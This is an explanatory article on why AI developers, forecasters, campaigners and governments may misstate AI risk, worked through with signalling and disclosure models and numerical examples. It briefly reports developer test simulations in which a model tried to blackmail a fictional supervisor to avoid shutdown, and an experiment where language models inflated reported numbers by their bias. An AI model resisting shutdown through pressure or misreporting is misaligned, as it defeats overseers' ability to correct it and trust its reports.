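# Strategic misreporting and signalling in AI risk forecasts

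## Who makes claims about AI risk, and why they may not say what they believe

Forecasts of AI risk are statements about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, or how soon AI powerful enough to cause one will exist. Governments consult them when deciding whether to regulate, and investors when deciding what to fund. The people who make these forecasts therefore often gain or lose from how others respond, and may not say what they believe. Strategic misreporting is deliberately stating, or leading others to infer, a belief one does not hold.

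Economists have modelled the problem since 1982, when Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel described an informed party advising an uninformed one. *The Confidence Game* (2026), a paper on how AI systems report their own uncertainty, summarises their finding that advice carries less information as the two parties' aims diverge, and eventually carries none. Such models describe incentives but cannot show that a particular person has misreported, and most people who make claims about AI risk have motives both to overstate and to understate it.

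### The parties and what they state

Forecasters give dates and probabilities, which they base on expert surveys, prediction markets (where people bet on outcomes) and trends in computing power. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these methods for the research organisation RAND. Markets and computing-power models give dates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. In the latest large survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

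Campaigners repeat such figures and add their own demands. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said the median view among researchers in another survey question was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". His institute holds that building superintelligence with present methods would end in disaster. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued that the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger.

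Developers make forecasts, publish test results and take positions on policy. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). His colleague Evan Hubinger gave a figure above 10% within a decade (NDTV Profit, 2026, *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'*). Published test results include simulations in which a model tried to blackmail a fictional supervisor to avoid shutdown. In October 2026, Anthropic told California's governor that governments should be able to ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk, and in the same letter opposed a duty to build "kill switches" for whole models (CNA, *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*).

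Governments also make claims about AI risk, and their claims affect markets and other governments. President Trump has dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times.

Investors and the public are mostly the audience for claims about AI risk. In October 2026, 33% of Americans told pollsters that the growth of AI brings a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The following month, Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and investors had to decide whether to buy them. Wilcox (2026) discussed the sale in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, an opinion column hostile to the company.

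### Motives in both directions

Andrew Ng, who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, gave NDTV Profit three reasons a developer might exaggerate the danger of its own product: to gain publicity, to impress investors who take danger as proof of power, and to encourage rules that shut out freely available models. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Associated Press that the large companies were using safety to build a "moat" against smaller ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now leads an advocacy group, suspects nearly the opposite, that the companies' talk is meant to dissipate the political will to regulate them. These two explanations of the same warnings differ on whether the companies want regulation, and neither rests on evidence of what executives privately believe. Ng also has a commercial interest in the question, since a business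 that teaches people to use AI does better if they are not afraid of it.

The reasons to play danger down are at least as concrete. Anthropic told investors in its share sale prospectus that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (reported in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Liability gives a company a financial incentive to find dangers before release (Axios, 2026, *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*), but also a reason not to write down what it fears, because a plaintiff could later read it out in court.

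The table sets out the main incentives by party. It lists what each could gain, whether or not anyone has acted on it.

| Party | What it could gain by stating a higher risk or an earlier date | What it could gain by stating a lower risk or a later date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Rules that weigh more on smaller rivals; investors impressed by the technology's power; a name for caution | Less regulation and liability; customers and government contracts; staff who stay |
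| Forecasters | Attention, funding and influence on policy | A name for sobriety; no embarrassment if nothing happens; less fuel for a race |
| Campaigners | Urgency that moves donors, members and legislators | A hearing from officials who dismiss extreme claims |
| Governments | Grounds for controlling the industry; rival states persuaded to slow down | Growth and investment; a lead over other countries; no blame for inaction |
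| Investors and chipmakers | Higher prices for shares in firms that seem to hold a powerful technology | No slowdown in building and buying |

Governments also have a reason to influence what others believe about their intentions. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that is close to gaining a decisive advantage from powerful AI and wants to convince a rival that it would not abuse that advantage, because a frightened rival might attack first. A state that would abuse the advantage has the same reason to sound restrained.

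Opposing incentives can affect the same figure, such as the share of AI research that AI systems already do. Sarma and colleagues observe that the evidence on this comes largely from staff at the leading laboratories, who have incentives to emphasise AI's growing contribution. They also expect laboratories to hesitate before sharing such figures, for fear of competitors, regulators and damage to their reputation. Outsiders cannot tell whether the combined effect makes the published figure too high or too low.

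Anthropic's prospectus shows why a statement about AI risk is weak evidence of what the speaker believes. The company wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and gave 93 of 335 pages to risk factors, against 38 in the filing of its rival SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. These warnings could reflect candour, advertising or the legal duty of companies that sell shares to disclose risks. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, noted that such lists are commonly sprawling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz read the same document and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot", with existential risk mentioned only briefly.

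### Misreporting, error and selection

Speakers can misreport their beliefs about AI risk by overstating the risk, understating it, omitting information or being vague. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but says 20% is overstating it. Someone who publishes nine reassuring test results but leaves out a worrying tenth is misreporting by omission. A vague claim such as "AGI is coming soon" is compatible with almost any belief if AGI is left undefined, and the survey medians of 2047 and 2116 show how much a forecast can depend on the definition.

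Omissions are hard to interpret because silence has many causes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) recorded that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not itself publish information about extreme risks, although Musk had called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. The company's silence would count as misreporting only if it withheld relevant information so that others would draw the wrong conclusion.

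Three other things can produce the same misleading statements without any misreporting.

The simplest reason a claim may be wrong is honest error. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked 19% more slowly with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. If they had told a regulator that AI was speeding up their work, they would have been sincere but wrong. Forecasters and laboratory staff also share social networks and incentives, so many of them may make the same mistake at once, which makes their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is.

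Motivated belief is close to misreporting. An engineer whose savings are in company shares may interpret each ambiguous test generously and, after some years, become fully convinced of a comfortable view. A penalty for lying would not change what the engineer says, because the engineer believes it. The statement still harms listeners in much the same way as a lie, because it reflects the speaker's interests more than the facts.

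Selection also distorts what an audience hears, even if every speaker is honest and unbiased. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 researchers put the risk at 2% and 200 put it at 20%, for an average of 5.6%. If a tenth of the first group and four-tenths of the second answer a survey, each group sends 80 replies and the survey average is 11%, about double the average for all 1,000. Selection can also make concern look lower than it is. If worried employees resign, a poll of those who remain will show less concern than there is across the profession. Sarma and colleagues list biased participant pools among the limits of existing timeline estimates.

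Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, warns that if people treat every signal as intentional, questioning what a company's statement means amounts to accusing the company of bad faith. A listener can reasonably doubt a statement without thinking the company is lying.

### One warning, worked through

Suppose a developer has built a new model and a government must decide whether to restrict it. In a similar case, CNA reported that the Trump administration ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two models on national security grounds, and that the Commerce Department later lifted the order. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

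The developer is the sender, which knows something and makes a statement. The government is the receiver, which hears the statement and acts. Before hearing it, the government believes there is a 30% chance that the model is dangerous, which is its prior. It will restrict the model if it comes to believe that chance is at least 50%.

The threshold depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *a* be the harm from releasing a dangerous model and *b* the harm from restricting a safe one. If the chance of danger is *p*, restriction is the better choice once *p* × *a* is at least (1 − *p*) × *b*, which happens when *p* reaches *b* / (*a* + *b*). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. A government that thought a dangerous release four times as harmful as a needless restriction would act at 20%, so it would restrict this model without consulting anyone.

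The developer has tested the model, but the government cannot see the result. The tests give an alarming result for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. An honest developer warns the government when the result is alarming, and otherwise says it found nothing.

Bayes' rule tells the government how far to move. It compares how often a warning would come from a dangerous model with how often one would come at all:

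chance of danger after a warning = (0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) ≈ 79%

Of 1,000 such models, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe. Warnings appear for 270 of the dangerous models and 70 of the safe ones, so 270 of the 340 models with warnings are dangerous. If the developer reports no warning, the chance of danger falls to 30 in 660, or about 4.5%. Without the developer's reports, the government would restrict nothing and let through all 300 dangerous models. With honest reports, it would let through 30 dangerous models and restrict 70 safe ones, making 100 mistakes in total.

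Suppose the developer wants above all to sell the model. If the government believes its reports, a developer with an alarming result does better to hide it, since a warning means restriction and a clean report means release. Honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its own behaviour alone. It can be an equilibrium for the developer to give a clean report whatever it found, and for the government to ignore the report and keep its estimate at 30%. Game theorists call this pooling, meaning that senders with different information behave alike, so their behaviour reveals nothing. A developer that wants restrictions because they hurt its rivals more than itself would warn every time, and the government would again keep its estimate at 30%.

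In a separating equilibrium, senders with different information behave differently, so the receiver can tell them apart. That happens here if the developer wants what the government wants, perhaps because the developer would have to pay for any damage. After a warning, the government then puts the risk at 79%. It still learns only the test results, which are wrong in a tenth of cases.

### What an honest sender faces

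The government rarely knows which sort of developer it is dealing with. Suppose it thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or to warn whether or not its model is dangerous. It would then expect warnings about 95% of dangerous models and 55% of safe ones, so after a warning it would put the chance that the model is dangerous at 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.385), or about 43%. That is too low for it to restrict the model, even though the developer may be honest and the model dangerous. In this example, a warning no longer leads to a restriction once the government puts the chance that the developer warns indiscriminately above one in three.

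Suspicion of concealment hurts the honest developer of a safe model in the same way. If readers think there is a 50% chance that the developer would hide any bad result, a clean report lowers their estimate of the probability that the model is dangerous only to about 20%. A report they trusted would lower it to 4.5%.

Some of this suspicion plainly exists. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey in which large majorities of Americans said that gaining power and replacing human workers were among the reasons AI companies encourage the use of AI. The question was about promoting AI, though, so it does not show how people weigh a company's warnings.

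Discounting also changes what a developer must say to convey its real estimate. If officials have learned to halve every probability that developers state, a developer that believes 20% must say 40%, because saying 20% would leave the officials believing 10%. If all developers do this, halving is the right response, and the result is an equilibrium in which every stated number is false but the officials are not deceived. This doesn't work for estimates above 50%, since a developer that believes 60% would have to state 120%. It also misleads people who don't know to halve the numbers. A journalist who takes the 40% at face value comes away with twice the developer's real estimate.

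Public statements about AI always have mixed audiences, and listeners do not all adjust for suspected bias in the same direction. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by sowing doubt, and a listener who has them in mind will assume that the true risk is higher than an AI developer admits. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that AI companies do something radically different and flood the debate with potential future risks. A reader he has persuaded will assume that the true risk is lower than the developer's figure. No single figure will lead both people to the developer's actual belief. The developer can state the figure it believes, explain how it reached it, and look for some way to back it up.

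## Statements that cost nothing and cannot be checked

An executive who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% loses nothing by saying so, and nobody can check whether the executive believes it. Economists call such statements cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a speaker whose stake in the outcome makes them biased can still pass on some information through cheap talk, but only in broad categories.

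### The model

The sender knows the true risk, a number between 0 and 1. The receiver knows only that every value is equally likely. After hearing the sender's message, the receiver chooses a level of restriction, also between 0 and 1, and wants it to match the risk. The sender wants it higher than the risk by a fixed amount *b*, which is the sender's bias. (In the earlier example *b* stood for a harm.) Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the restriction it wants and the one it gets:

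receiver's loss = (restriction − risk)²

sender's loss = (restriction − risk − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.3, a fully informed receiver would choose 0.3, but the sender would want them to choose 0.4. Both parties know *b*.

Suppose the receiver takes every figure at face value. A sender who knows that the risk is 7% will then say 17%, because that produces the restriction it wants. A receiver who expects this will subtract 10 points, and the sender will then do better by saying 27%. Whatever the receiver subtracts, the sender gains by adding 10 points more than that, so no discount is stable. If officials halve every figure and developers double theirs, the arrangement is stable only if the developers want the officials to end up with the right estimate.

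If each level of risk has its own message, the sender can exaggerate by choosing the message for a risk 0.1 higher, however the messages are worded.

### Why broad categories survive

A sender who can report only "low" or "serious" risk cannot exaggerate a forecast by just 10 points. The two reports lead to quite different restrictions, and the stricter one may be more than the sender wants.

Let the sender say "low" below some cut *t* and "serious" above it. A receiver who hears "low" knows only that the risk lies between 0 and *t*, and its best choice is the midpoint, *t*/2. After "serious" its best choice is (*t* + 1)/2. For the sender to use the two words as intended, it must be indifferent between them when the risk is exactly *t*. At that point it wants *t* + *b*, which must therefore lie halfway between the two restrictions:

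*t* + *b* = (2*t* + 1)/4, so *t* = 0.5 − 2*b*

With *b* = 0.1, the cut is at 0.3, and the receiver chooses 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "serious". A sender who knows the risk is 0.3 wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices. If the risk is 0.2, the sender wants 0.3 and says "low", because 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65 is. If the risk is 0.35, the sender wants 0.45 and says "serious". The sender would not gain by using the other word in either case.

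The same reasoning applies to more categories. Hasani Balyani, Amiri-Margavi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out the algebra. Indifference at every cut makes each category wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If there are *N* categories and the lowest has width *w*, the widths add up to *Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. The lowest category has a positive width only if

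2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

For *b* = 0.1, two categories give 0.4, which is below the limit of 1, and three give 1.2, which is above it. The condition for two categories is 4*b* < 1, so once *b* reaches 0.25, two categories are impossible and nothing the sender says can inform the receiver.

The table gives the finest categories possible at several levels of bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues calculated most of the cuts.

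| Bias *b* | Most categories | Cuts between them | Receiver's average loss, as a share of its loss without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.01, 0.35 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 37% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 100% |

This is one reason why "serious risk" can carry information when "17%" cannot. At a bias of 0.1, a receiver who hears "17%" can conclude only that the risk is below 30%. If the receiver believed the exact figure, senders who knew the risk was 7% would start saying "17%" too. Although vagueness can hide a belief, here it makes "serious risk" believable. Only senders who know that the risk is at least 30% say it, so the receiver raises the restriction to 0.65 from the 0.5 it would choose without advice.

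The categories are widest at the end of the scale the sender leans towards. A campaigner with a bias of 0.1 towards restriction says "serious" for any risk from 30% to 100%, so the campaigner's reassurance is more precise than the alarm. A company with an equal bias the other way admits serious risk only when the risk is above 70%, and denies it for anything lower.

Bias also hurts the sender. At *b* = 0.1, the sender's average loss is about 0.041 with two categories, but would be 0.01 if it could commit to stating the exact truth. Before learning the risk, the sender would therefore prefer to give up the option to exaggerate.

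### When nobody listens

The receiver may ignore even a sender with little bias. In a "babbling" equilibrium, the sender's messages are unrelated to the risk and the receiver ignores them. Krishna and Morgan (1999), in *A Model of Expertise*, explain why this equilibrium always exists. The receiver is right to ignore uninformative messages, and the sender gains nothing by making them informative if the receiver will ignore them anyway. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, both parties expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most categories, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, corrected part of the proof that equilibria with categories exist and confirmed the theorem.

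The same thing happens to the developer in the earlier example that wants restriction whatever its tests found. If some message could raise the government's estimate from 30% to the 50% at which it restricts, the developer would send it after an alarming result and after a clean one. The message would then be certain to come whether the model was dangerous or safe:

chance of danger after the message = (0.30 × 1) / (0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 1) = 30%

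A leaning towards restriction does not always have this effect. Suppose a campaigner has seen the test results and would restrict any model with at least a 20% chance of being dangerous. That chance is either 79% or about 4.5%, depending on the result. The campaigner and the government want the same thing in both cases, so the government can believe the campaigner's warning. Only someone who would restrict even at 4.5% would warn every time. By the earlier threshold formula, that person must think a dangerous release is at least 21 times as harmful as a needless restriction.

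### When lying has a cost

A speaker who makes a false statement often risks a penalty after an audit, has to fake figures or feels guilty. In the main example in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008), lying lowers the sender's payoff by *k* times the square of the gap between what the sender knows and what it claims. Senders then exaggerate, and listeners correct for it.

Suppose *b* = 0.1 and *k* = 0.5, so that a lie reduces the sender's payoff half as much as missing the preferred restriction by the same distance. Kartik's formulas then imply that a sender who knows the risk is 14% says 30%, one who knows it is 32% says 50%, and one who knows it is 70% says 90%. The exaggeration approaches *b*/*k*, or 20 percentage points, as the risk rises. Listeners who know the sender's incentives can work out the true risk from each of these figures.

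These listeners see through the exaggeration, but the sender cannot stop exaggerating, because if it stated its real estimate of 32%, they would take it to mean 16%. No sender can claim a risk above 100%, so every sender who knows that the risk is above about 76% says 100%, and listeners cannot tell an estimate of 80% from one of 95%.

A cost of lying therefore makes language less literal and more informative. Without it, a sender with a bias of 0.1 could convey only two categories. The cost also lets senders with larger biases communicate. In Kartik's example, they can convey some information until the bias reaches *k* + 0.25, which is 0.75 here.

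Exaggeration can persist even where lying carries no penalty, because some listeners do not correct for it. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) models a sender who cares about the average response of a mixed audience. Suppose a quarter of the audience believes every figure, the rest decode it correctly, and the sender wants the average belief to be 10 points above the truth. If the true risk is 20%, the sender says 60%. A quarter of the audience believes 60%, three-quarters correctly infer 20%, and the average is 30%, as intended. If only an eighth were credulous, the sender would have to say 100% to get the same average. A more sophisticated public can therefore face more exaggerated claims, because the sender has fewer people to mislead and must mislead each of them further.

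Kartik and colleagues proved their result for quantities without an upper limit, such as share prices. Dates for the arrival of powerful AI also have no upper limit, so a sender who wants it to seem distant can always give a later date. But probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a sender whose estimate is already high cannot exaggerate it much further.

In Crawford and Sobel's model, bias only destroys information, so a firm has reason to reduce its own conflict of interest. But a firm that can profit from credulous listeners may prefer to keep the conflict. Kartik and colleagues see in this result a possible case for making banks separate their analysts from their dealmakers, which would protect naive investors without affecting those who already allow for the bias. The equivalent at an AI company would be to separate the staff who assess risks from those who sell the product or lobby for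 it.

### Alarmed and dismissive witnesses

Legislators rarely rely on one adviser. Krishna and Morgan modelled a decision-maker who hears two experts speak in public, one after the other. Both experts know the truth, and everyone knows their biases.

If both experts lean the same way, the decision-maker gains nothing by hearing the more biased one. Suppose a legislature hears two alarmed witnesses with biases of 0.025 and 0.11. The milder witness alone could convey four categories, with cuts at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and reduce the legislature's average loss to 10% of what it would be without advice. In an equilibrium Krishna and Morgan worked out, both testify, the cuts fall at about 0.006, 0.12 and 0.34, and the average loss is 30%. The legislature would do better in that case to hear only the milder witness. A panel of several people who all want strict regulation can look like strong evidence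 even when it adds nothing to the testimony of its most moderate member.

Witnesses with opposing biases are more useful. Suppose the true risk is 50%, but an alarmed witness wants the legislature to act as if it were 60%, and a dismissive witness wants 40%. The alarmed witness speaks first. The legislature accepts her figure unless the dismissive witness objects, in which case it uses a figure 20 percentage points lower.

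If she says 50%, he gains nothing by objecting, because his objection would lower the legislature's figure to 30%, which is as far from what he wants as 50% is. If she says 55%, he objects, and the legislature acts on 35%. That is 25 points below what she wanted, whereas honesty would have left her 10 points short. Under this rule, a small exaggeration backfires but a large one works. If she says 80%, his objection brings the legislature down to 60%, which is what she wanted.

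Krishna and Morgan proved that no equilibrium of such a hearing reveals the whole truth. Hearing both sides still always helps, unless both witnesses are extremists, in which case the legislature learns nothing from either one or from the two together. In the published version of *A Model of Expertise* (2001), they added that an extended debate with a chance of rebuttal may reveal the whole truth. A hearing may therefore reveal more if the witnesses can answer each other than if they only give opening statements.

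The case for opposed advisers depends on whether the decision-maker can only take advice or can also delegate the decision. In the model in *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, a decision-maker who can delegate prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones.

Legislatures also face more than one question at a time. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that when the unknown has several dimensions, two or more senders can generally reveal it fully, however large their conflict with the receiver. A 2000 version of the paper applied this result to legislative committees, whose views often differ from those of the whole chamber. The distance between a committee's ideal policy and the chamber's matters less than whether each committee has some direction in which it has no reason to mislead.

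An alarmed witness who wants stricter rules may still agree with the legislature about which danger is the worst, and a company that wants laxer rules may agree with it about which precautions are cheapest. The legislature could then ask the witness about the worst danger and the company about the cheapest precautions. Questions on which interests match are hard to find in practice. For instance, a company that hopes to burden its rivals has a reason to mislead the legislature about the cost of precautions too.

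### When the bias is unknown

Crawford and Sobel assumed that the receiver knows the sender's bias. In AI policy, people disagree even about the direction of developers' bias. Some think developers exaggerate the danger, and others think they play it down.

Doubt about whether a sender is honest weakens its warnings, as in the earlier example where the government's belief rose only to 43%. Doubt about the direction of a sender's bias can make its warnings more informative. A sender with a known bias of 0.3 towards restriction can convey nothing. But if the receiver thinks the bias is equally likely to be 0.3 towards restriction or 0.3 against it, and the sender again says "low" or "serious", some information gets through. In equilibrium, a sender biased towards restriction says "serious" when the risk is above 0.2, and one biased against it says "serious" only when the risk is above 0.8.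 The receiver chooses 0.66 after "serious" and 0.34 after "low", and its average loss is about 69% of what it would be without advice.

This works because some senders lean towards restriction and others lean against it. If they all leaned towards restriction by 0.3, they would say "serious" so often that listeners would learn nothing from it. When some lean the other way, "serious" may be a reluctant admission. The argument also requires each listener to be unsure which way a sender leans. If some listeners are certain that developers exaggerate and the rest are certain that they minimise, each group discounts what developers say in its own way, and neither learns anything when the bias is this large.

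### What happens in experiments

People tend to reveal more than the theory predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues summarise a laboratory test of Crawford and Sobel's model by the economists Cai and Wang. Senders passed on less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', but still more than the most informative equilibrium allows. One explanation is that people dislike lying even when there is no penalty for it. Kartik cites several experiments that support this, and treats this dislike as one source of the costs in his model.

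Two senders also convey more information than one in the laboratory, at least when there is more than one question. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) tested Battaglini's idea in a game with two dimensions, each with two possible values. In equilibrium, each sender tells the truth about a different dimension, and together they reveal everything even though their overall interests conflict with the receiver's. In the experiment, how much information the two senders conveyed depended on whether a sender's interests matched the receiver's on a given dimension and on how many messages the senders could choose from.

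Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave the sender's role to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B, which are no longer leading AI models. In each trial, the model saw a number between 0 and 1, a bias and the payoff rule, and then wrote one message. The 12,000 messages covered five levels of bias, 200 numbers and three sets of instructions. One set stressed honesty and another stressed the sender's own payoff.

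Message scores ranged from 0, for no information, to 1, for full information. At a bias of 0.12, the models scored 0.78, while the theoretical maximum in equilibrium is 0.18. At a bias of 0.01, they scored 0.94, while the maximum is 0.53. The models stated roughly the true number plus their bias instead of using broad categories, and they behaved nearly the same under both sets of instructions. This resembles the inflated but decodable language in Kartik's model, although the models faced no penalty for lying.

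These results may overstate how much a real listener would learn from the messages. The researchers decoded them with a statistical method fitted to the true numbers, which a government hearing a single warning could not do. The Llama model passed only 1 of 15 comprehension checks on the game, though the result held without that model.

Neither kind of experiment resembles an AI company deciding what to tell a regulator. A researcher may find lying unpleasant, as laboratory subjects do, but a corporate statement passes through lawyers and press officers, who can each make it slightly more favourable without feeling that they have lied. Overcommunication in the laboratory is therefore better evidence about what an engineer will say under questioning than about what a press release will contain.

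### Many audiences and repeated statements

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender speaks once, to one listener. A speaker who would mislead each of several audiences in private may have no reason to mislead them when addressing them all together.

Suppose a developer wants regulators to act as if the risk were 0.3 lower than it is, and investors, who take danger as a sign of power, to act as if it were 0.3 higher. It could tell neither group anything credible in private, because both biases exceed 0.25. If it has to make one statement to both and cares about them equally, overstating the risk hurts it with regulators as much as it helps with investors, so its best policy is to state the exact truth. If regulators matter three times as much to it as investors, the biases only partly cancel. This leaves a bias of 0.15 towards a lower figure, which is small enough for the developer to say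 credibly which of two categories the risk falls into.

Regulators and investors read the same share prospectus, so a company has less room to tell each group what it wants to hear. That constraint disappears if the company can brief each audience separately, or if they take different meanings from the same words. A warning that "advanced AI could be catastrophic" may sound like a reason for caution to a regulator and like a boast to an investor, in which case the company can please both without revealing anything.

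Repeated statements also help listeners, because a pattern can reveal a bias even if nobody ever learns whether the warnings were right. In the government example, an honest developer warns about 34% of its models. Suppose the government thinks a developer is equally likely to be honest or to warn every time. An honest developer would issue three warnings in a row only about 4% of the time, so after three warnings the government should put the chance that the developer is honest at about 4%.

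A developer that wants the government to heed its future warnings therefore has a reason not to raise alarms about safe models. But this assumes that each model is as likely to be dangerous as the last. If the technology is becoming more dangerous, an honest developer will also warn several times in a row, and the government may dismiss its warnings when they matter most. Predictions of extinction cannot be checked afterwards, because nobody would be left to check them.

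A government that builds its own testing institute will know more from its own tests, but developers may respond by telling it less. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) extended Crawford and Sobel's model by giving the receiver an unbiased signal that the sender cannot see. She found that, with quadratic losses, this private information can make the sender's advice less informative. The government should therefore consider vaguer statements from developers a possible drawback of the institute.

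## Choosing which evidence to show and which tests to run

AI developers also publish evidence that outsiders can check, such as test results and accounts of security incidents. Economists call this verifiable disclosure, in which the sender can withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A developer can still mislead by leaving out bad results or by running tests that are unlikely to produce any.

### Why silence should look like bad news

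Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may leave the label blank, but may not print a false one. Grossman argued that buyers should take a blank label to mean an empty box, because a seller with even three apples could have printed "at least three". By the same logic, "at least six" means exactly six, since a seller with seven would have claimed seven. Economists call this process unravelling. Paul Milgrom made a similar argument, also in 1981.

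Suppose developers have tested their models for safety on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is safest and every score is equally common. When a developer publishes no result, readers assume its score is the average among developers that haven't published. If only developers above 0.8 publish, that average is 0.4, so developers between 0.4 and 0.8 would look safer if they published too. Once they do, the average among those that haven't published drops to 0.2, so developers above 0.2 publish. The average halves at each step until everyone publishes, except perhaps a developer that scored 0 and has nothing to gain.

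Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that the process cannot stop earlier. Wherever the cutoff for publishing lies, a developer just below it scores higher than the average for developers who stay silent, so it would rather publish.

Grossman showed that this happens even with a single seller, because it depends on buyers' suspicion rather than on competition. If AI developers behaved this way, governments would only need to ban false test results, not require publication.

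Unravelling is often incomplete in real markets. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that food companies with good products volunteer nutrition labels while those with bad ones often do not. Sellers also delay bad news or bury it in complicated documents.

A sender may also not know what its audience counts as good news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) gives this uncertainty as a reason for firms to stay quiet. In the apple example, everyone prefers more apples, but a test showing that a model is very good at finding security flaws may please investors and alarm regulators, so a developer that publishes the result cannot be sure it will benefit.

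### When withholding pays

Publishing evidence can be risky. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a trade-off between transparency and security: the information that lets outsiders hold a company to account can also help people who want to cause harm. Competitors may also learn how a developer works from a detailed report on its model's dangerous abilities.

Robert Verrecchia modelled disclosure with a fixed cost in 1983. Let the cost be *c* and let developers publish when their score is above a cut *T*. A developer exactly at the cut gets *T* − *c* by publishing. If it stays silent, readers assume the average score below the cut, which is *T*/2. The developer is indifferent when

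*T* − *c* = *T*/2, so *T* = 2*c*

If publishing costs 0.1, developers that score below 0.2 publish nothing, and readers treat them as if they had scored 0.1. A developer that scored 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 after the cost of publishing, compared with 0.1 if it stayed silent. If publishing costs 0.5 or more, nobody publishes.

Readers are right on average in this model, so publishing costs developers money without raising the average value readers put on them. Smith points out that a firm would therefore prefer to promise in advance never to publish. When publishing costs 0.1, four-fifths of developers publish and the average developer loses 0.08.

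A developer with only rough tests can withhold its results more easily than one with precise tests. This follows from a later result of Verrecchia's, which Richardson (2001) summarises in *Discretionary Disclosure*. The more precise a firm's information is, the less favourable it has to be for the firm to disclose it, because withholding precise information hurts the firm more.

Readers may also be unsure whether a silent developer has any results to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, offered two theories of why managers withhold information whose disclosure would not affect the firm's future earnings. In the theory that later work took up, investors do not know whether a manager has the information, and a manager without it cannot prove they lack it. Managers with bad news can therefore stay silent, and investors cannot distinguish them from managers with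 no news.

Suppose each developer has a 50% chance of having a safety score, and scores are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Developers without one average 0.5. Those that withhold a score below *T* average *T*/2. Readers therefore value silence at

(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × *T* × *T*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5 × *T*)

A developer at the cutoff is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, so this must equal *T*. The equation simplifies to *T*² + 2*T* = 1, so *T* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

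Of 1,000 such developers, 500 have no results, 293 publish and 207 withhold. A developer that scored 0.1 benefits greatly from withholding, because readers value it at 0.41. Developers that never ran the test lose out, because readers value them at 0.41 too, instead of 0.5.

The more likely readers think it is that a developer has results, the less it can hide:

| Chance that a developer has results | Scores it withholds | Share of silent developers that are withholding |
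|---|---|---|
| 50% | below 0.41 | 29% |
| 80% | below 0.31 | 55% |
| 90% | below 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | below 0.09 | 90% |

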